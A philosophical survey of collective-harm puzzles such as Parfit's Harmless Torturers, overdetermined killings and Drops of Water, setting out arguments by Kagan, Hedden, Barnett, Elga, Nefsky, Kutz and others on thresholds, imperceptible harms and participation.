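- In three-valued logic, a borderline statement is neither true nor false but indefinite. "The victim is in pain" then changes from false to indefinite at one switch, and from indefinite to true at another.
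- Supervaluationists call a statement true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise. Each of these ways puts a boundary somewhere, so it is true that there is one, although there may be no particular switch of which it is true that the boundary is there.

All three theories therefore support Kagan's claim that there is a threshold. But the victim may not be able to feel a boundary in the use of the word "pain". If only perceptible differences matter morally, as Kagan and Gunnemyr both assume, crossing that boundary may not harm anyone.

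Hedden's solution is to give up that assumption and ask how painful each state is, rather than whether the victim is "in pain". He argues that "exactly as much" is transitive for any quality. If each state were exactly as painful as the one before it, the last would be exactly as painful as the first. So at least one state is not exactly as painful as the one before it, whether or not the victim can tell. Kagan had made a similar point in a footnote. The sorites paradox depends on the thought that one grain never makes a heap, and it doesn't require the further claim that one grain makes no difference of any kind.

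This seems to me-too small a shift to matter until one looks at what it does to Nefsky's reply.

It is hard to deny that one switch never takes someone from no pain to pain, but much easier to deny that neighbouring states are exactly as painful as each other, because one could be very slightly more painful. Nefsky's reply succeeds against Kagan's argument but not against Hedden's.

Hedden argues against the view that only differences a person can detect matter morally. He asks us to imagine an animal that feels many levels of pain but can tell two pains apart only when one is very slight and the other intense. It is implausible that moderate pain is no worse for this animal than slight pain. He also compares the view to defining "exactly as hot as" as giving the same thermometer reading. These are good reasons to think that undetected differences can matter, although the animal's pains differ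 by far more than one turn of a switch.

### Barnett's staircase

Barnett tried to avoid disputes about both reports and vagueness. He argues against the claim that adding or removing one drop of water can never change how much a thirsty person suffers. In his example, 10,000 travellers with painful thirst each stand on a different step of a 10,000-step staircase. The canteen on step 1 holds one drop, the canteen on step 2 holds two, and so on up to a full pint of 10,000 drops at the top. Before they drink, the traveller on step 1 suggests that everyone else move down a step while she goes to the top.

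The traveller from step 1 gets a pint instead of a drop and suffers far less. Everyone else loses one drop. If a drop never matters, none of them suffers more, so the total suffering should go down. But there is still one traveller on each step, with the same canteens as before. If the travellers all experience thirst alike, the total suffering can't have changed, so a drop must sometimes matter.

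The move can also be repeated. After 10,000 moves, each traveller is back on her original step with her original canteen, though every move supposedly helped someone and hurt nobody. Barnett's own argument needs only one move, which is an advantage because adding up 10,000 improvements would again require the disputed assumption of transitivity.

The argument assumes that total suffering falls when one person suffers much less and nobody else's suffering changes. This is a Pareto principle, which concerns what is better for a group when some members gain and none lose. Erik Carlson, Magnus Jedenheim-Edling and Jens Johansson questioned it in 2021, although they too reject the idea that no small step matters. Giving up the principle would block Barnett's conclusion, but it would also imply something hard to accept, that the travellers who moved down suffer more as a group although none of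 them suffers more.

Martin Montminy's 2022 reply is more attractive. He rejects both the view that a drop never helps and Barnett's view that it can, and argues that in a range of cases it is indeterminate whether a drop makes a difference. The travellers then can't say that the move definitely hurts nobody, so they can't treat it as an improvement with no downside. They also don't have to find a drop that definitely matters. The indeterminacy explains why it seems so odd to look for the exact drop. But it gives little support to the torturer's defence that one more turn definitely does no harm.

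Even if every drop matters, the doubt about Glover Pairs remains, because giving one person a pint can seem to matter more than giving 10,000 people a drop each. The staircase is a problem for this claim too. If the claim were true, it would be better to move everyone else down a step so that the person at the bottom could have the pint at the top, even though this only rearranges the same people. Barnett suggests a possible defence, drawn from the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve, that a very weak claim to help may not count against a very strong one. On that view, a torturer who hurts a thousand people imperceptibly might do something less bad than one who puts a single person in agony, but still harmful.

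### Elga's lotteries

Elga (2023), in *Against the no-difference argument*, needs only one victim, so he can do without any principle about groups. A thousand people each decide whether to raise a hand, and a machine zaps the victim at a power level equal to the number of raised hands. Level 0 causes no discomfort and level 1,000 causes horrible discomfort, but the victim can't distinguish neighbouring levels. Someone who defends raising a hand relies on two claims:

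- **No Threshold:** no level is worse than the level just below it.
- **Permissible:** if only one person's well-being is at stake, and an act would leave that person no worse off whatever the circumstances turn out to be, the act is permissible.

Elga argues from three premises that these can't both be true. The premises apply to lotteries over power levels as well as to single levels.

The premise called Harm is that if you may give the victim one option instead of another, the first isn't worse for the victim than the second. This is plausible because the case involves no other considerations, such as a promise or a special obligation. Worsen is the premise that a lottery becomes worse if you replace a chance of one result with an equal chance of a much worse result and leave the other chances alone. Nobody would trade a one-in-a-million chance of a billion dollars for a one-in-a-million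 chance of a year of extreme discomfort, whatever other prizes the two tickets had in common. Endpoints just restates a fact about the case, that level 1,000 is much worse than level 0.

A four-level machine is enough to show how the argument works. Assume that level 3 is much worse than level 0, and suppose for the sake of argument that no level is worse than the one below it. Someone draws one of three balls at random, and the victim has one of two tickets.

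| Ball drawn | Level with ticket A | Level with ticket B |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 | 1 |
| White | 1 | 2 |
| Blue | 2 | 3 |

Suppose you can swap the victim's ticket A for ticket B. Whichever ball comes up, the victim gets the next level instead, and by No Threshold that is not worse. By Permissible, you may then make the swap, and by Harm, ticket B is not worse than ticket A.

Both tickets give a 1 in 3 chance of level 1 and a 1 in 3 chance of level 2. They differ only in the remaining 1 in 3 chance, which is of level 0 for ticket A and level 3 for ticket B. By Worsen and Endpoints, ticket B is worse, which contradicts the previous result. With the full machine, the swap replaces a 1 in 1,000 chance of no discomfort with a 1 in 1,000 chance of the worst discomfort.

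Elga's argument doesn't rely on the victim's reports, the transitivity of "exactly as painful as" or a theory of vagueness. It also doesn't imply that things definitely get worse at a particular level. A supervaluationist can agree that some level is worse than the one below it and deny that this is true of any particular level, so Montminy's appeal to indeterminacy is no objection.

It is hard to resist the argument by rejecting Worsen. A third ticket might give level 1 for red, level 2 for white and level 0 for blue. Ticket B is clearly worse than this ticket, since it gives the same levels for red and white but level 3 for blue. The third ticket offers exactly the same chance of each level as ticket A. So anyone who denies that B is worse than A has to say that it matters to the victim which colour goes with which level, and that is hard to believe.

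Another response is to keep No Threshold and give up Permissible. An act could then be wrong even though it was certain to leave the victim no worse off. Someone who can't accept unfelt harms can take this option, but it doesn't help the person who raises a hand, because that person needs both claims.

Elga says explicitly that his argument does not refute other inefficacy arguments. Someone can grant that raising a hand might make things worse but say that the chance is too small to affect whether it is permissible. Elga shows only that one argument for the permissibility of raising a hand fails, not that raising a hand is always wrong.

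### A series in which no step is worse

Hedden's point about "exactly as painful as" doesn't guarantee that every collective harm has a threshold, because two outcomes can be on a par, meaning that neither is better but they are not exactly equal. For example, a job in philosophy may be neither better nor worse than a job in journalism, and this may remain true if the philosophy job comes with an extra $100. If the two jobs had been exactly equal, the extra $100 would have made the philosophy job better.

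Hedden describes a torture case in which the pain grows more intense as more people flip their switches, but alternates between throbbing and burning. A slightly stronger burning pain is on a par with a slightly weaker throbbing pain, and vice versa. No state is worse than the one before it, yet the last is far worse than the first. Parfit's case is different because only the intensity of the pain changes. Climate change might be closer to Hedden's case. A small increase in emissions could make some people worse off and others better off, and even affect who will exist, and there may be no exact way to weigh these effects.

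Hedden uses a rule called Prospectism, which he takes from the philosopher Caspar Hare, to condemn flipping a switch here. When two outcomes are on a par, the ranking of outcomes has a gap, which can be filled by ranking one above the other or ranking them equally. There are many consistent ways to fill all the gaps. An act is permissible only if, on at least one of the completed rankings, no alternative has a higher expected value.

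Suppose there are three torturers, and you think it equally likely that none, one or both of the others will flip their switches. If you don't flip yours, the number of flipped switches will be 0, 1 or 2. If you do, it will be 1, 2 or 3. These are the same chances that Elga's two tickets offer. Writing V(0) for the value of the outcome with no switches flipped, and so on, the advantage of not flipping is

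⅓ × [V(0) + V(1) + V(2)] − ⅓ × [V(1) + V(2) + V(3)] = ⅓ × [V(0) − V(3)].

The outcomes that are on a par cancel out. Every way of filling in the gaps in the ranking must put zero flipped switches above three, so not flipping always has the higher expected value, and flipping is wrong. Hedden notes that the same reasoning applies to the original torturers, so they act wrongly even if he is mistaken about unfelt differences in pain.

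Miriam Schoenfield has defended a rule that would permit flipping. Under this rule, you are not required to choose either of two options if you are certain that neither will bring about greater value than the other. Hedden concedes that it is odd to forbid an act when you know that it won't make the outcome worse, and he leaves his conclusion conditional on Prospectism. But Elga's argument gives Hedden's conclusion some further support. In the burning and throbbing case, No Threshold is true, so anyone who thinks flipping is permissible must reject either Harm or Worsen.

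What Prospectism permits depends heavily on what you know about the other torturers. If you know exactly how many will flip their switches, you are choosing between two neighbouring states that are on a par, and Prospectism lets you flip yours. If everyone knows that everyone else will flip, the victim can end up in terrible pain without anyone breaking the rule. If your knowledge is partial, the answer depends on the probabilities and on how much parity there is. Knowing how many others will flip wouldn't excuse one of Kagan's torturers. Even if he knew that 777 others would flip their switches, he wouldn't know whether his, the 778th, was one of those that make the pain worse.

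### When there is no fact about whether an act matters

*Difference‐Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy*, a recent paper in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, discusses collective harms that have no sharp threshold. In some of these cases, it may be indeterminate whether a given total is harmful, or whether one more contribution plays any causal role. This indeterminacy is metaphysical, meaning it lies in the world and not just in our words or knowledge. The paper argues that it makes theories based on difference-making or expected outcomes hard to use in deciding what to do.

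*Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* distinguishes indeterminacy from ordinary uncertainty, where you don't know which outcome your act will lead to. When it is indeterminate which outcome your act will lead to, finding out more may not help.

Expected value can still count against an act when there is no fact about exactly where a harm begins. Hedden suggests condemning an act if it has a lower expected value than some alternative on every acceptable way of settling what is indeterminate. Suppose each of 1,000 torturers has a switch, and the victim's pain becomes agony somewhere between the 400th and the 600th switch, with no fact about exactly where. If a torturer thinks the number of others who flip their switches is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 999, he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of crossing the line wherever we draw it, so the indeterminacy makes no difference to the case against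 him.

It does make a difference if the torturer knows that exactly 450 others will flip their switches. Flipping his own then crosses the line into agony only if we draw that line at 451. If we draw it anywhere else, he does nothing to bring about the agony, so his act isn't wrong by Hedden's test. A torturer with nothing to gain should presumably still not flip his switch, but someone who gets a real benefit from contributing, such as a driver, has a better excuse.

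*Difference‐Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy* offers another reason not to contribute to a harm, which is that contributing makes the harm more secure. The idea comes from a theory of causation, and Gunnemyr explains it in terms of distance. If a harm might or might not happen, an act can bring it closer to happening, or take it further from not happening, without settling whether it happens. The 451st switch does this wherever the line is. This reason is pro tanto, meaning that other reasons can outweigh it.

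How close a harm is depends on which possibilities we count as relevant. Frank Hindriks has objected that a principle of this kind is too flexible, and that it goes wrong when people are firmly unwilling to act in some way. Gunnemyr and Touborg (2024) defend the principle and argue that Hindriks's alternative has counterintuitive results in cases of pre-emption and low probability. Consequentialists have a more basic reason to hesitate. A harm can become more secure without anyone being worse off, so they would have to accept that there can be a reason not to contribute even when contributing makes no difference to people's lives.

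## The view that an act can be wrong as one of a set

Someone who is sure that one turn of a switch harms nobody can still condemn the Harmless Torturers by considering all the turns together, as Parfit recommended in 1984. The second of the five mistakes he identified is to consider only the effects of each act by itself. He argued that an act that harms no one may still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. Similarly, an act that benefits no one may be what someone ought to do because it is one of a set that together benefit people.

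### Two shooters and a poisoner

In Parfit's first example, which doesn't involve tiny effects, X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. On Parfit's account, an act harms someone only if that person would have been better off without it. The man would have died even if one of them had not fired, so neither X nor Y harmed him. If only the effects of single acts matter, then neither shot was wrong because of its effects, which Parfit thought absurd.

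One response is to reject that account of harm and say that each shooter harmed the man. Parfit kept the account because it gives the right answer in other cases. Suppose you can save either one person's life or another person's arm, and you know that someone else will save the life if you don't. Saving a life is normally the greater benefit, but here you should save the arm, since otherwise its owner will lose it needlessly.

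In another case, X tricks a man into drinking poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Before the poison has any effect, Y, acting independently, kills him painlessly. Y shortens the man's life by a few minutes but spares him the pain, so Y does not make him worse off overall. X's poison makes no difference either, because Y would have killed him without it. Parfit again says that X and Y harm the man together, and that this is why both act wrongly.

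Now suppose that Y can save a third person only by doing something that will also kill the poisoned man immediately and painlessly. Y does it because the man is about to die anyway. Parfit thinks that Y acts rightly and that X is "the real murderer", although Y killed the man.

### Which acts belong to the set

These verdicts depend on who counts as a member of the group. Under Parfit's rule, the people who together harm someone are the smallest group that would have prevented the harm if every member had acted differently. The group has to be the smallest because, as Parfit points out, the man would also have lived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently. The rule excludes Fred Astaire. It also excludes the Y who saves a third person, because that Y would not have killed the man if X hadn't poisoned him.

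Chappell points out that the rule therefore depends on what people would have done in other circumstances. For example, Sam is about to kill someone, and Jane can save another innocent person only by killing Sam's victim first. If she does it only because the victim is doomed, she is outside the group and acts rightly. If she would have done it even if the victim weren't doomed, she and Sam are the smallest group, and under the rule she acts wrongly too. Jane does the same thing with the same results in both cases. Her willingness to kill someone who wasn't doomed is a good reason to think badly of her, but it is odd for her act to be wrong because of that willingness under a principle about the effects of acts.

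The rule fails in what Parfit called the Third Rescue Mission, where five people stand on a platform that needs only four to raise the lift and save a hundred miners. Parfit wanted to say that the five save the miners together. But the lift would have stayed down if any two of them had stepped off. There are ten such pairs, so there is no single smallest group, and none of the pairs is the whole group of five. Parfit admitted that the rule needed an addition.

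Large collective harms usually have this structure. If 1,000 factory owners pollute and pollution from any 600 of them is enough to cause deaths, any 401 could have prevented the deaths by stopping, and there are an enormous number of such groups.

In 2015 the philosopher Neil Feit suggested a repair as part of a theory of plural harm, which is harm that several events do together even if none of them does it alone. He proposed that a group of events harms someone if it is one of these minimal groups or a combination of them. Applied to benefits, this gives the answer Parfit wanted, because the ten pairs on the platform combine into the group of five.

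Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023), in *Plural harm*, found a case where the repair leads to a contradiction. A man with a terrible headache takes two painkillers. Either one alone would have cured the headache, but taking both gives him heartburn. He would have taken either pill without the other. Each pill harms him, because without it he would have had neither headache nor heartburn. By Feit's rule, the two pills together therefore harm him. But if he had taken neither, he would still have the headache, so by the matching rule for benefits the two pills together benefit him. The same pair of events can't leave him both worse off and better off overall.

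Going back to minimal groups alone would avoid this problem, but it gives the wrong answer when two people independently inject someone with substances that are harmless separately and deadly together. The victim would have lived if either injection had not been given, so each injection is a minimal group by itself, and the pair is not one. Carlson and colleagues think no case of two acts harming someone together could be clearer. A better definition may still be found, but until then, saying that people "together" caused a harm restates the puzzle more than it solves it.

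### Whether the two shots harm anyone

Petersson (2018), in *Over-Determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities*, makes the more basic objection that the pair of shots doesn't make the man worse off either. His own example is a journal that rejects a paper on the advice of two reviewers, when one bad review would have been enough. Each reviewer would have advised rejection whatever the other did. So if they had not both advised it, one of them still would have, and the author would be no better off. Likewise, if X and Y had not both fired, one of them still would have, and the man would still be dead. If X's shot is harmless because the man would have died without it, the pair is harmless for the same reason.

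Petersson thinks that people miss this because they hear "if they had not both fired" as "if neither had fired". That reading is reasonable for accomplices, since if one had backed out, the other might have too, but X and Y act independently. When there is a plot, each accomplice probably makes a difference by agreeing to it, so there is less need to appeal to the pair.

The best reply is that Petersson makes the wrong comparison. We usually judge what people did by what else they could have done, which may not be what they would have done otherwise. Carlson and colleagues discuss a man who chokes a philosopher and would have dismembered him if he hadn't been using what he learned in anger management. The choking was still wrong, because he could have left the philosopher alone. Likewise, X and Y could both have held their fire, and then their victim would have lived. They aren't excused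 by the fact that one of them would have fired if they hadn't both done so.

This reply answers Petersson by showing that X and Y together had a better option, but X had no such option by himself because he could not stop Y from shooting. The reply therefore supports the claim that the pair acted wrongly without explaining why X acted wrongly.

Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, agrees that each shooter may have acted wrongly but explains why differently. He argues that each shot is wrong because of whatever qualifies it as a member of the set. Each shot starts a process that will kill the man unless something else kills him first. Petersson calls this a causal tendency, and it is a fact about that particular shot, not about shots in general. It helps his case if each shot can be a cause of the death even though the other would have been enough to kill the man.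 Schaffer, in *Overdetermining Causes*, defends a view of this kind, arguing that when two rocks hit a window together, each throw is a cause of the window's breaking.

The explanation fits cases where the people involved have nothing to do with one another. Petersson thinks the collapse of Newfoundland's cod stock was probably overdetermined, so that each crew could truthfully say the cod would have disappeared just as fast without them. The crews needn't have belonged to the same union or known of each other. They are connected because each one's fishing helped to use up the cod. The same pattern can occur without any agents, as when food poisoning and an unrelated brain haemorrhage would each have killed someone at the same moment. Both are bad for the victim, though neither is part of a joint activity.

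It is harder to see why a consequentialist should care about a causal tendency that makes nobody worse off. If it counts for anything, there must be some small sacrifice that people should make to avoid starting such a process, even when they know the sacrifice will help no one. Petersson doesn't say that consequentialists have to accept this, only that those who want to condemn each shooter should appeal to something of this kind instead of to membership alone.

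### The Single Torturer

Parfit also used sets of acts to explain what the Harmless Torturers do wrong, and he tested this explanation with a case called the Single Torturer. One morning only one torturer comes to work. Each of the thousand victims is already in pain from natural causes, about as much as five hundred turns of the switch would produce. The torturer knows this and presses a button that turns each victim's switch once. No victim can feel the difference.

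This press has the same effects as the 501st press on an ordinary day. If the Single Torturer does nothing wrong, those effects can't be what makes the press wrong on an ordinary day. The explanation must then involve the other torturers, so something like the appeal to sets is needed. If the Single Torturer does act wrongly, the effects of one press are enough to explain why it is wrong, without reference to the other torturers' presses.

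Parfit was inclined to think that the Single Torturer acts wrongly, but he knew many people who disagreed, and he found their view "not implausible". In 1984 he therefore recommended the less controversial explanation, which appeals to what groups do together.

But the appeal to groups faces a problem. Under Parfit's principle, each member of a group acts wrongly if they would together cause suffering when enough of them act, and would cause the most suffering when all of them act. Each member must also know this and believe that enough of the others will act. The appeal was meant to satisfy people who think that pain can't get worse unnoticed, but on their view 999 torturers cause just as much suffering as a thousand. It is then false that the victims suffer most when all the torturers act, so the principle no longer implies that any of them acts wrongly. Parfit said that the principle needed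 a complicated qualification, which he did not spell out.

The arguments about unfelt pain also count against the Single Torturer. If Hedden is right, some turns of the switch make the pain worse even though the victim can't tell, and the Single Torturer can't know that his turn isn't one of them. This argument applies whether people or nature caused the existing pain. People may be reluctant to condemn him because he does so little to each victim, even though he has a thousand victims.

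### Parfit's change of mind

In his 1988 draft *What We Together Do*, Parfit decided that he could explain all these cases without appealing to sets. The draft is unfinished and, according to a note at the start, very rough. An important section on sets of acts is only an outline, so the draft is better evidence of the direction of his thinking than of a settled view.

The draft relies on a distinction between two senses of "right". An act is objectively right if the agent ought to do it given all the morally relevant facts, and subjectively right if the agent ought to do it given what the agent has reason to believe. Parfit thought that we should be concerned with subjective rightness when we decide what to do or whom to blame.

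When people need to coordinate, a group can act wrongly, in the objective sense, even though each member acts rightly. In Chappell's example, two surgeons have lost each other on a crowded station platform. If both board the first train, they will save ten lives. If both wait for the second, they will save two, and if they take different trains, they will save nobody. If both take the second train, neither surgeon could have done better by acting differently alone, since a surgeon who took the first train without the other would have saved no one. But they could have saved eight more people if both had taken the first train.

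Your actions are part of my circumstances when I ask what I should do, but not when we ask what we should do. Parfit saw no contradiction in saying that each of us acted rightly and that we acted wrongly, just as people who are each weak can be strong together.

He thought that in practice the surgeons need only ask what each of them should do. Even if each thinks the other equally likely to take either train, boarding the first saves five lives in expectation (10 × 1/2) and boarding the second saves one (2 × 1/2), so both should board the first.

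The two shooters also did worse together than they could have, though neither could have improved the outcome alone. Parfit later said that they acted wrongly together in the objective sense, but that neither did so individually. In 1984 he had mistakenly inferred from the first claim that each acted wrongly. If neither knew that the other was about to shoot, each had reason to believe that his shot would kill the man. Each therefore acted wrongly in the subjective sense, and Parfit thought it would not be unjust to punish each as severely as a successful murderer.

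This is a better explanation than the appeal to the pair. On this explanation, X acted wrongly because of what he had reason to expect when he pulled the trigger, and he would have acted just as wrongly if the second bullet had come from a gun that went off by accident.

For the torturers, Parfit went back to the effects of single acts, and replaced the Single Torturer with a torturer's innocent nephew, who has no professional guilt. The nephew's uncle offers him a turn on the machine. The nephew knows that the machines are half-primed, as if half the torturers had already pressed their buttons, but his uncle says that nobody else is at work and that lightning did it. The nephew would be acting alone if this is true, and adding to what other people have done if it is a lie. The victims would suffer the same either way, and Parfit could not see why the moral objection to pressing the button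 should depend on whether the uncle is telling the truth.

Parfit made the same point about the thirsty men. If the cart already holds water, a helper's reason to add a pint can't depend on whether that water came from other helpers or from a gutter.

The water example is very persuasive. The nephew's case is a little less so, because someone can accept that the lightning makes no difference to the victims and still think it matters whether one joins in other people's cruelty. Also, the comparison shows only that pressing the button is either wrong in both versions or wrong in neither. To conclude that it is wrong in both, one has to be surer that adding to the torturers' work is wrong than that adding to the lightning's effects is harmless, as most people probably are.

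One objection is that appealing to sets of acts still depends on facts about single acts. We have to decide who is in the group, and doing the same kind of thing as the others can't be enough, because a torturer whose button is disconnected adds nothing to the victims' pain. Parfit thought that only people whose acts have real, if imperceptible, effects should count. We also have to decide how strong each member's reason is. Shares of the total can't settle this when some acts do more than others, so we have to look at the difference each act makes.

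Parfit still saw a practical use for thinking about groups. A driver in Los Angeles who doesn't repair a faulty exhaust may feel nothing about the trivial effect on each person who breathes the air. It may help the driver to remember that the city's polluters together make people's lives worse and may kill some people with weak lungs. Parfit borrowed the philosopher C. D. Broad's phrase "moral microscope" for this way of making small effects visible.

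### When enough others will act anyway

The 1988 view has its least comfortable results when people know what the others will do. Suppose that X and Y have made no agreement, but each is certain that the other will shoot. Neither expects his own shot to shorten the man's life, so act consequentialism gives neither a reason not to shoot. Parfit accepted this. He added that they might still deserve blame for their motives, depending on details such as whether they were obeying orders or trying to shield each other from responsibility for the killing.

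Such certainty is rare, and he thought that act consequentialists could condemn most realistic versions of the case. If X and Y agreed beforehand to shoot, each made it more likely that the other would, so each acted wrongly in agreeing. If they had no agreement but there was even the slightest chance that the other would not fire, each could have saved the man by holding fire and could not have made things worse.

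That last argument is weaker for pollution, because stopping usually has some downside. Suppose the 1,000 factory owners' pollution will kill 500 people if at least 600 of them pollute. If an owner thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that exactly 599 others will pollute, stopping would prevent an expected 0.0000005 deaths. A fairly small loss to the owner's workers could outweigh that.

An owner who knows that stopping alone would save nobody could still save people by persuading others to stop. If all 1,000 are polluting, an owner who stopped and persuaded 400 others to stop would save 500 lives. In 1984 Parfit said that people who have done the best they can by themselves should also ask whether they could have persuaded a group to do better. This advice still applies after his change of mind, because persuading people is a single act with its own effects.

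On the 1984 view, by contrast, every one of the 1,000 owners may be acting wrongly, however certain each is about the rest. Many people will find that more plausible. But Parfit treated benefits differently, saying that people have no moral reason to join a group of helpers if they believe that it is already too large or that joining would make it so. The latecomer at the full water cart therefore need not add another pint. Extended to harms, this rule would have excused the two shooters when each knew about the other, because one shooter would have been enough. So on this view a surplus killer still has a reason not to kill, even though a surplus helper has no reason to help. That may well be right, but neither surplus act changes what happens to anyone, so the difference must rest on something other than effects, such as an objection to taking part in a killing.

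## The view that taking part matters even when it makes no difference

Some philosophers think that taking part matters in collective harms such as pollution, as well as in killings. They think a person can have a reason to pour a pint into the water cart, or to stop a factory's smoke, even if doing so leaves everyone exactly as well off as before, but they disagree about what the reason is.

### Helping without making a difference

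People who say an act "won't make a difference" usually conclude that it would be useless. Julia Nefsky, who had earlier replied to Kagan's argument about thresholds, rejected this conclusion in "How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference" (2017). She thinks an act can help bring about an outcome even if the outcome would have been the same without it. In *Featured Philosop-her* (2016), she pointed out that people sometimes see voting this way. A voter can think of her vote as real progress towards electing a candidate without supposing it will decide the election.

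The theory relies on a distinction between being part of the cause of an outcome and helping to bring it about. Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, illustrates it with passengers bailing out a sinking ship with buckets. Infallible pumps will start just in time if the passengers fall behind. If the passengers keep up, each bucketful is part of what keeps the ship afloat, but none helps, because the pumps would have saved the ship anyway. Without the pumps, each bucketful could help, even if the ship would have stayed afloat with one fewer.

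Fanciullo, in *What Is the Point of Helping?*, sets out Nefsky's conditions. Suppose that an act of some kind could be part of what causes an outcome. It could then help to bring the outcome about if and only if all of these are possible at the time of the act:

- The outcome will occur.
- The outcome will not occur.
- The outcome will fail to occur at least partly because there were not enough acts of that kind.

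Nefsky explains the last condition with the example of a parking meter. A driver finds that the meter already has enough money to last until six. She adds more, although she knows that parking is free after six. The police see a time later than six on the meter and don't give her a ticket, so her coins are part of the reason she escapes one. She might still have got a ticket for parking over the line, but not for underpaying, so the extra coins were superfluous.

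In Nefsky's version of Drops of Water, there are ten thousand helpers and ten thousand thirsty men. Before the cart leaves, the men might or might not get enough water, and if they don't, it will be partly because too few people poured. So each pint could help relieve their thirst, even if no single pint changes how any of them feels. Nefsky's theory also implies that a factory owner has a reason not to pollute while it is unsettled whether 600 of the 1,000 factories will pollute. It implies no such reason for an owner when at least 900 others are certain to pollute, or for a shooter when another bullet is certain to kill the victim.

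In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, Nefsky (2023) argues that any satisfactory answer to the inefficacy objection must show that a contribution can be useful. She imagines that Bill Gates has set up a perfectly reliable machine to fill any space the helpers leave in the cart, so the men will get all their water whatever the helpers do. Surely the helpers have more reason to pour when there is no machine and the men depend on them. A theory that appeals only to solidarity or membership in the group that helps can't explain this unless it assumes that a pint is useful without the machine and useless with it.

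Nefsky treats harms that will happen anyway as a separate problem. She doesn't think her theory has to explain why George the chemist should refuse to develop weapons that someone else will develop, or why an extra shooter should hold fire. But she finds it intuitive that the last Harmless Torturer has some reason not to turn the dial, even if the full harm is inevitable by then.

### Whether such help has a point

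Fanciullo replaces the other helpers with a single machine that will release either 9,999 pints into the cart or none. The chance that it releases the water is the same as the chance that enough helpers would have poured theirs. You have the only other pint. It would not help the men by itself, and nobody would notice it on top of 9,999 others, so pouring it seems pointless. But Nefsky's conditions appear to hold, because the men may go thirsty for lack of water in the cart.

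Nefsky could reply that her conditions concern acts, and a machine doesn't act. Fanciullo then imagines 9,999 machines that each hold one pint and are as likely to release it as a human helper would be. This reply implies that you have a reason to pour alongside 9,999 people but none alongside the machines, even if everyone else on Earth will die without the water. In another case, the other people don't intend to give anything, but the floor is slippery and they may spill their pints into the cart by accident. Their spills count as acts, so you have as much reason to pour as you would among willing helpers. Nefsky could require the acts to be intentional, but Fanciullo objects that this wouldn't explain why other people's intentions should matter.

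A better reply is to count every pint, wherever it comes from. Parfit's comparison between water from other helpers and water from a gutter supports this. It seems reasonable to pour alongside 9,999 separate machines, or among people who may slip, if the men might otherwise go thirsty. The case of the single machine still needs an answer. Someone who accepts Hedden's or Barnett's arguments can say that the pint isn't pointless even there, because an extra drop might slightly relieve somebody's thirst. Nefsky can't rely on this, because she wants her theory to work even if a drop never makes a difference.

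Nye, Youngman and Williams (2024), in *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits*, describe a similar case that doesn't involve imperceptible effects. You can help to unionise either the day shift or the night shift at your workplace. The day shift needs three organisers, and three other workers will come forward if a childcare bill passes. The bill has a 50% chance of passing. If it passes, they don't need you, and if it fails, you can't succeed alone. The night shift needs four organisers, and you have a 50% chance of persuading three others to join you. You should obviously choose the night shift, because you have a 50% chance of making the difference there. But Nefsky's conditions hold for both shifts, since each campaign could succeed or could fail for lack of organisers.

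Nefsky suggests that a reason to help is stronger when the outcome matters more, when the act plays a larger causal role, and when the chance of success is closer to 50%. None of these factors clearly favours the night shift. The day shift has the same structure as Fanciullo's single machine, because either all the other contributions will arrive or none will. But in the day shift, nobody can appeal to an unnoticed benefit to show that the extra contribution has a point.

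Nye and colleagues propose measuring how much an act helps by its chance of making a difference. On Nefsky's theory, a vote for a candidate with a 50% chance of winning has a 50% chance of helping, though its chance of deciding a US presidential election might be 1 in 60 million. On the revised theory, the vote still has a 50% chance of helping, but only to a very small degree. People may find this a more appealing reason to vote than the remote chance of a tie. But the reason is exactly as strong as the expected benefit of voting, so the theory no longer gives people a reason to contribute when they have no chance of making a difference.

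Asker thinks that even on Nefsky's original theory, the reason to take part will often be weak. New laws or alternative foods may do more than shoppers to reduce the suffering of farmed animals, and too few shoppers may change their habits in time. If so, refusing to buy one chicken has only a small chance of playing a small part. Nefsky objected that expected value sometimes gives reasons so weak that minor convenience outweighs them, and Asker argues that Nefsky's theory does the same. Nefsky could insist that reasons to help are strong by default, but defenders of expected value could say the same about reasons based on any chance of making a difference.

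### Sharing in a project

In his book *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz bases accountability on what people intend to do together. Nefsky's *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* explains this view with Kutz's example of a picnic. While one friend fetches drinks from the car, the other spreads the blanket on a flower bed and ruins the flowers. The first friend didn't touch the flowers but acted with what Kutz calls a participatory intention, the intention to do one's part in a joint project. This makes the friend an "inclusive" author of what the two did together, and so accountable for the result. The friend may owe the gardener an apology or some help with the cost.

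Each Harmless Torturer is accountable in this way if they all see themselves as doing their part in torturing the victims. The same goes for two shooters who plan a killing together, even if one bullet would have been enough. Kutz's view does not apply to X and Y if each shoots independently, because they have no joint project.

A person can be accountable for a harm without having acted wrongly. As Kutz says, the friend at the car did nothing wrong. A defender of his view can reply that the torturers, unlike the friend, know that their project will do harm and should therefore stay out of it. Nefsky doubts this is enough. If a torturer knows in advance that joining in will make no difference to the harm, it isn't clear why being one of the people who together cause it should make the act wrong. Many people will still think it does, because each torturer goes to work to help hurt people.

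Polluters are much harder to fit into this account. The 1,000 factory owners may never have met, and none is trying to do a share of the polluting. Kutz recognised that many harms are "unstructured" in this way. Drivers and shoppers, for example, don't intend to contribute to a joint project of damaging the climate or exploiting workers.

One could extend the account by saying that polluters could join a project to prevent the harm. An owner who cleans up a factory would then be doing a part in protecting people's health. But Nefsky asks why cleaning up would count as doing one's part if it does nothing for the project. The extended account seems to assume that cleaning up is useful, which the inefficacy objection denies. If doing one's part only means expressing concern, the owner could do that by holding up a banner while still polluting.

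Wieland and van Oeveren proposed in 2020 that people can participate in a harm without any special intention, as long as they add to the quantity that causes it, such as the amount of pollution in the air, and enough others do too. This covers the factory owners, but Nefsky argues that it covers too much. In one example, two starving hikers need food from a vending machine that sells granola bars for four dollars and gives no change. One passer-by has a five-dollar bill, another has a ten-dollar bill, and a third has a quarter. The two bills together buy three bars, and adding the quarter would not buy a fourth. On this view, adding it would make the third person a participant, but there seems to be no moral reason to do so.

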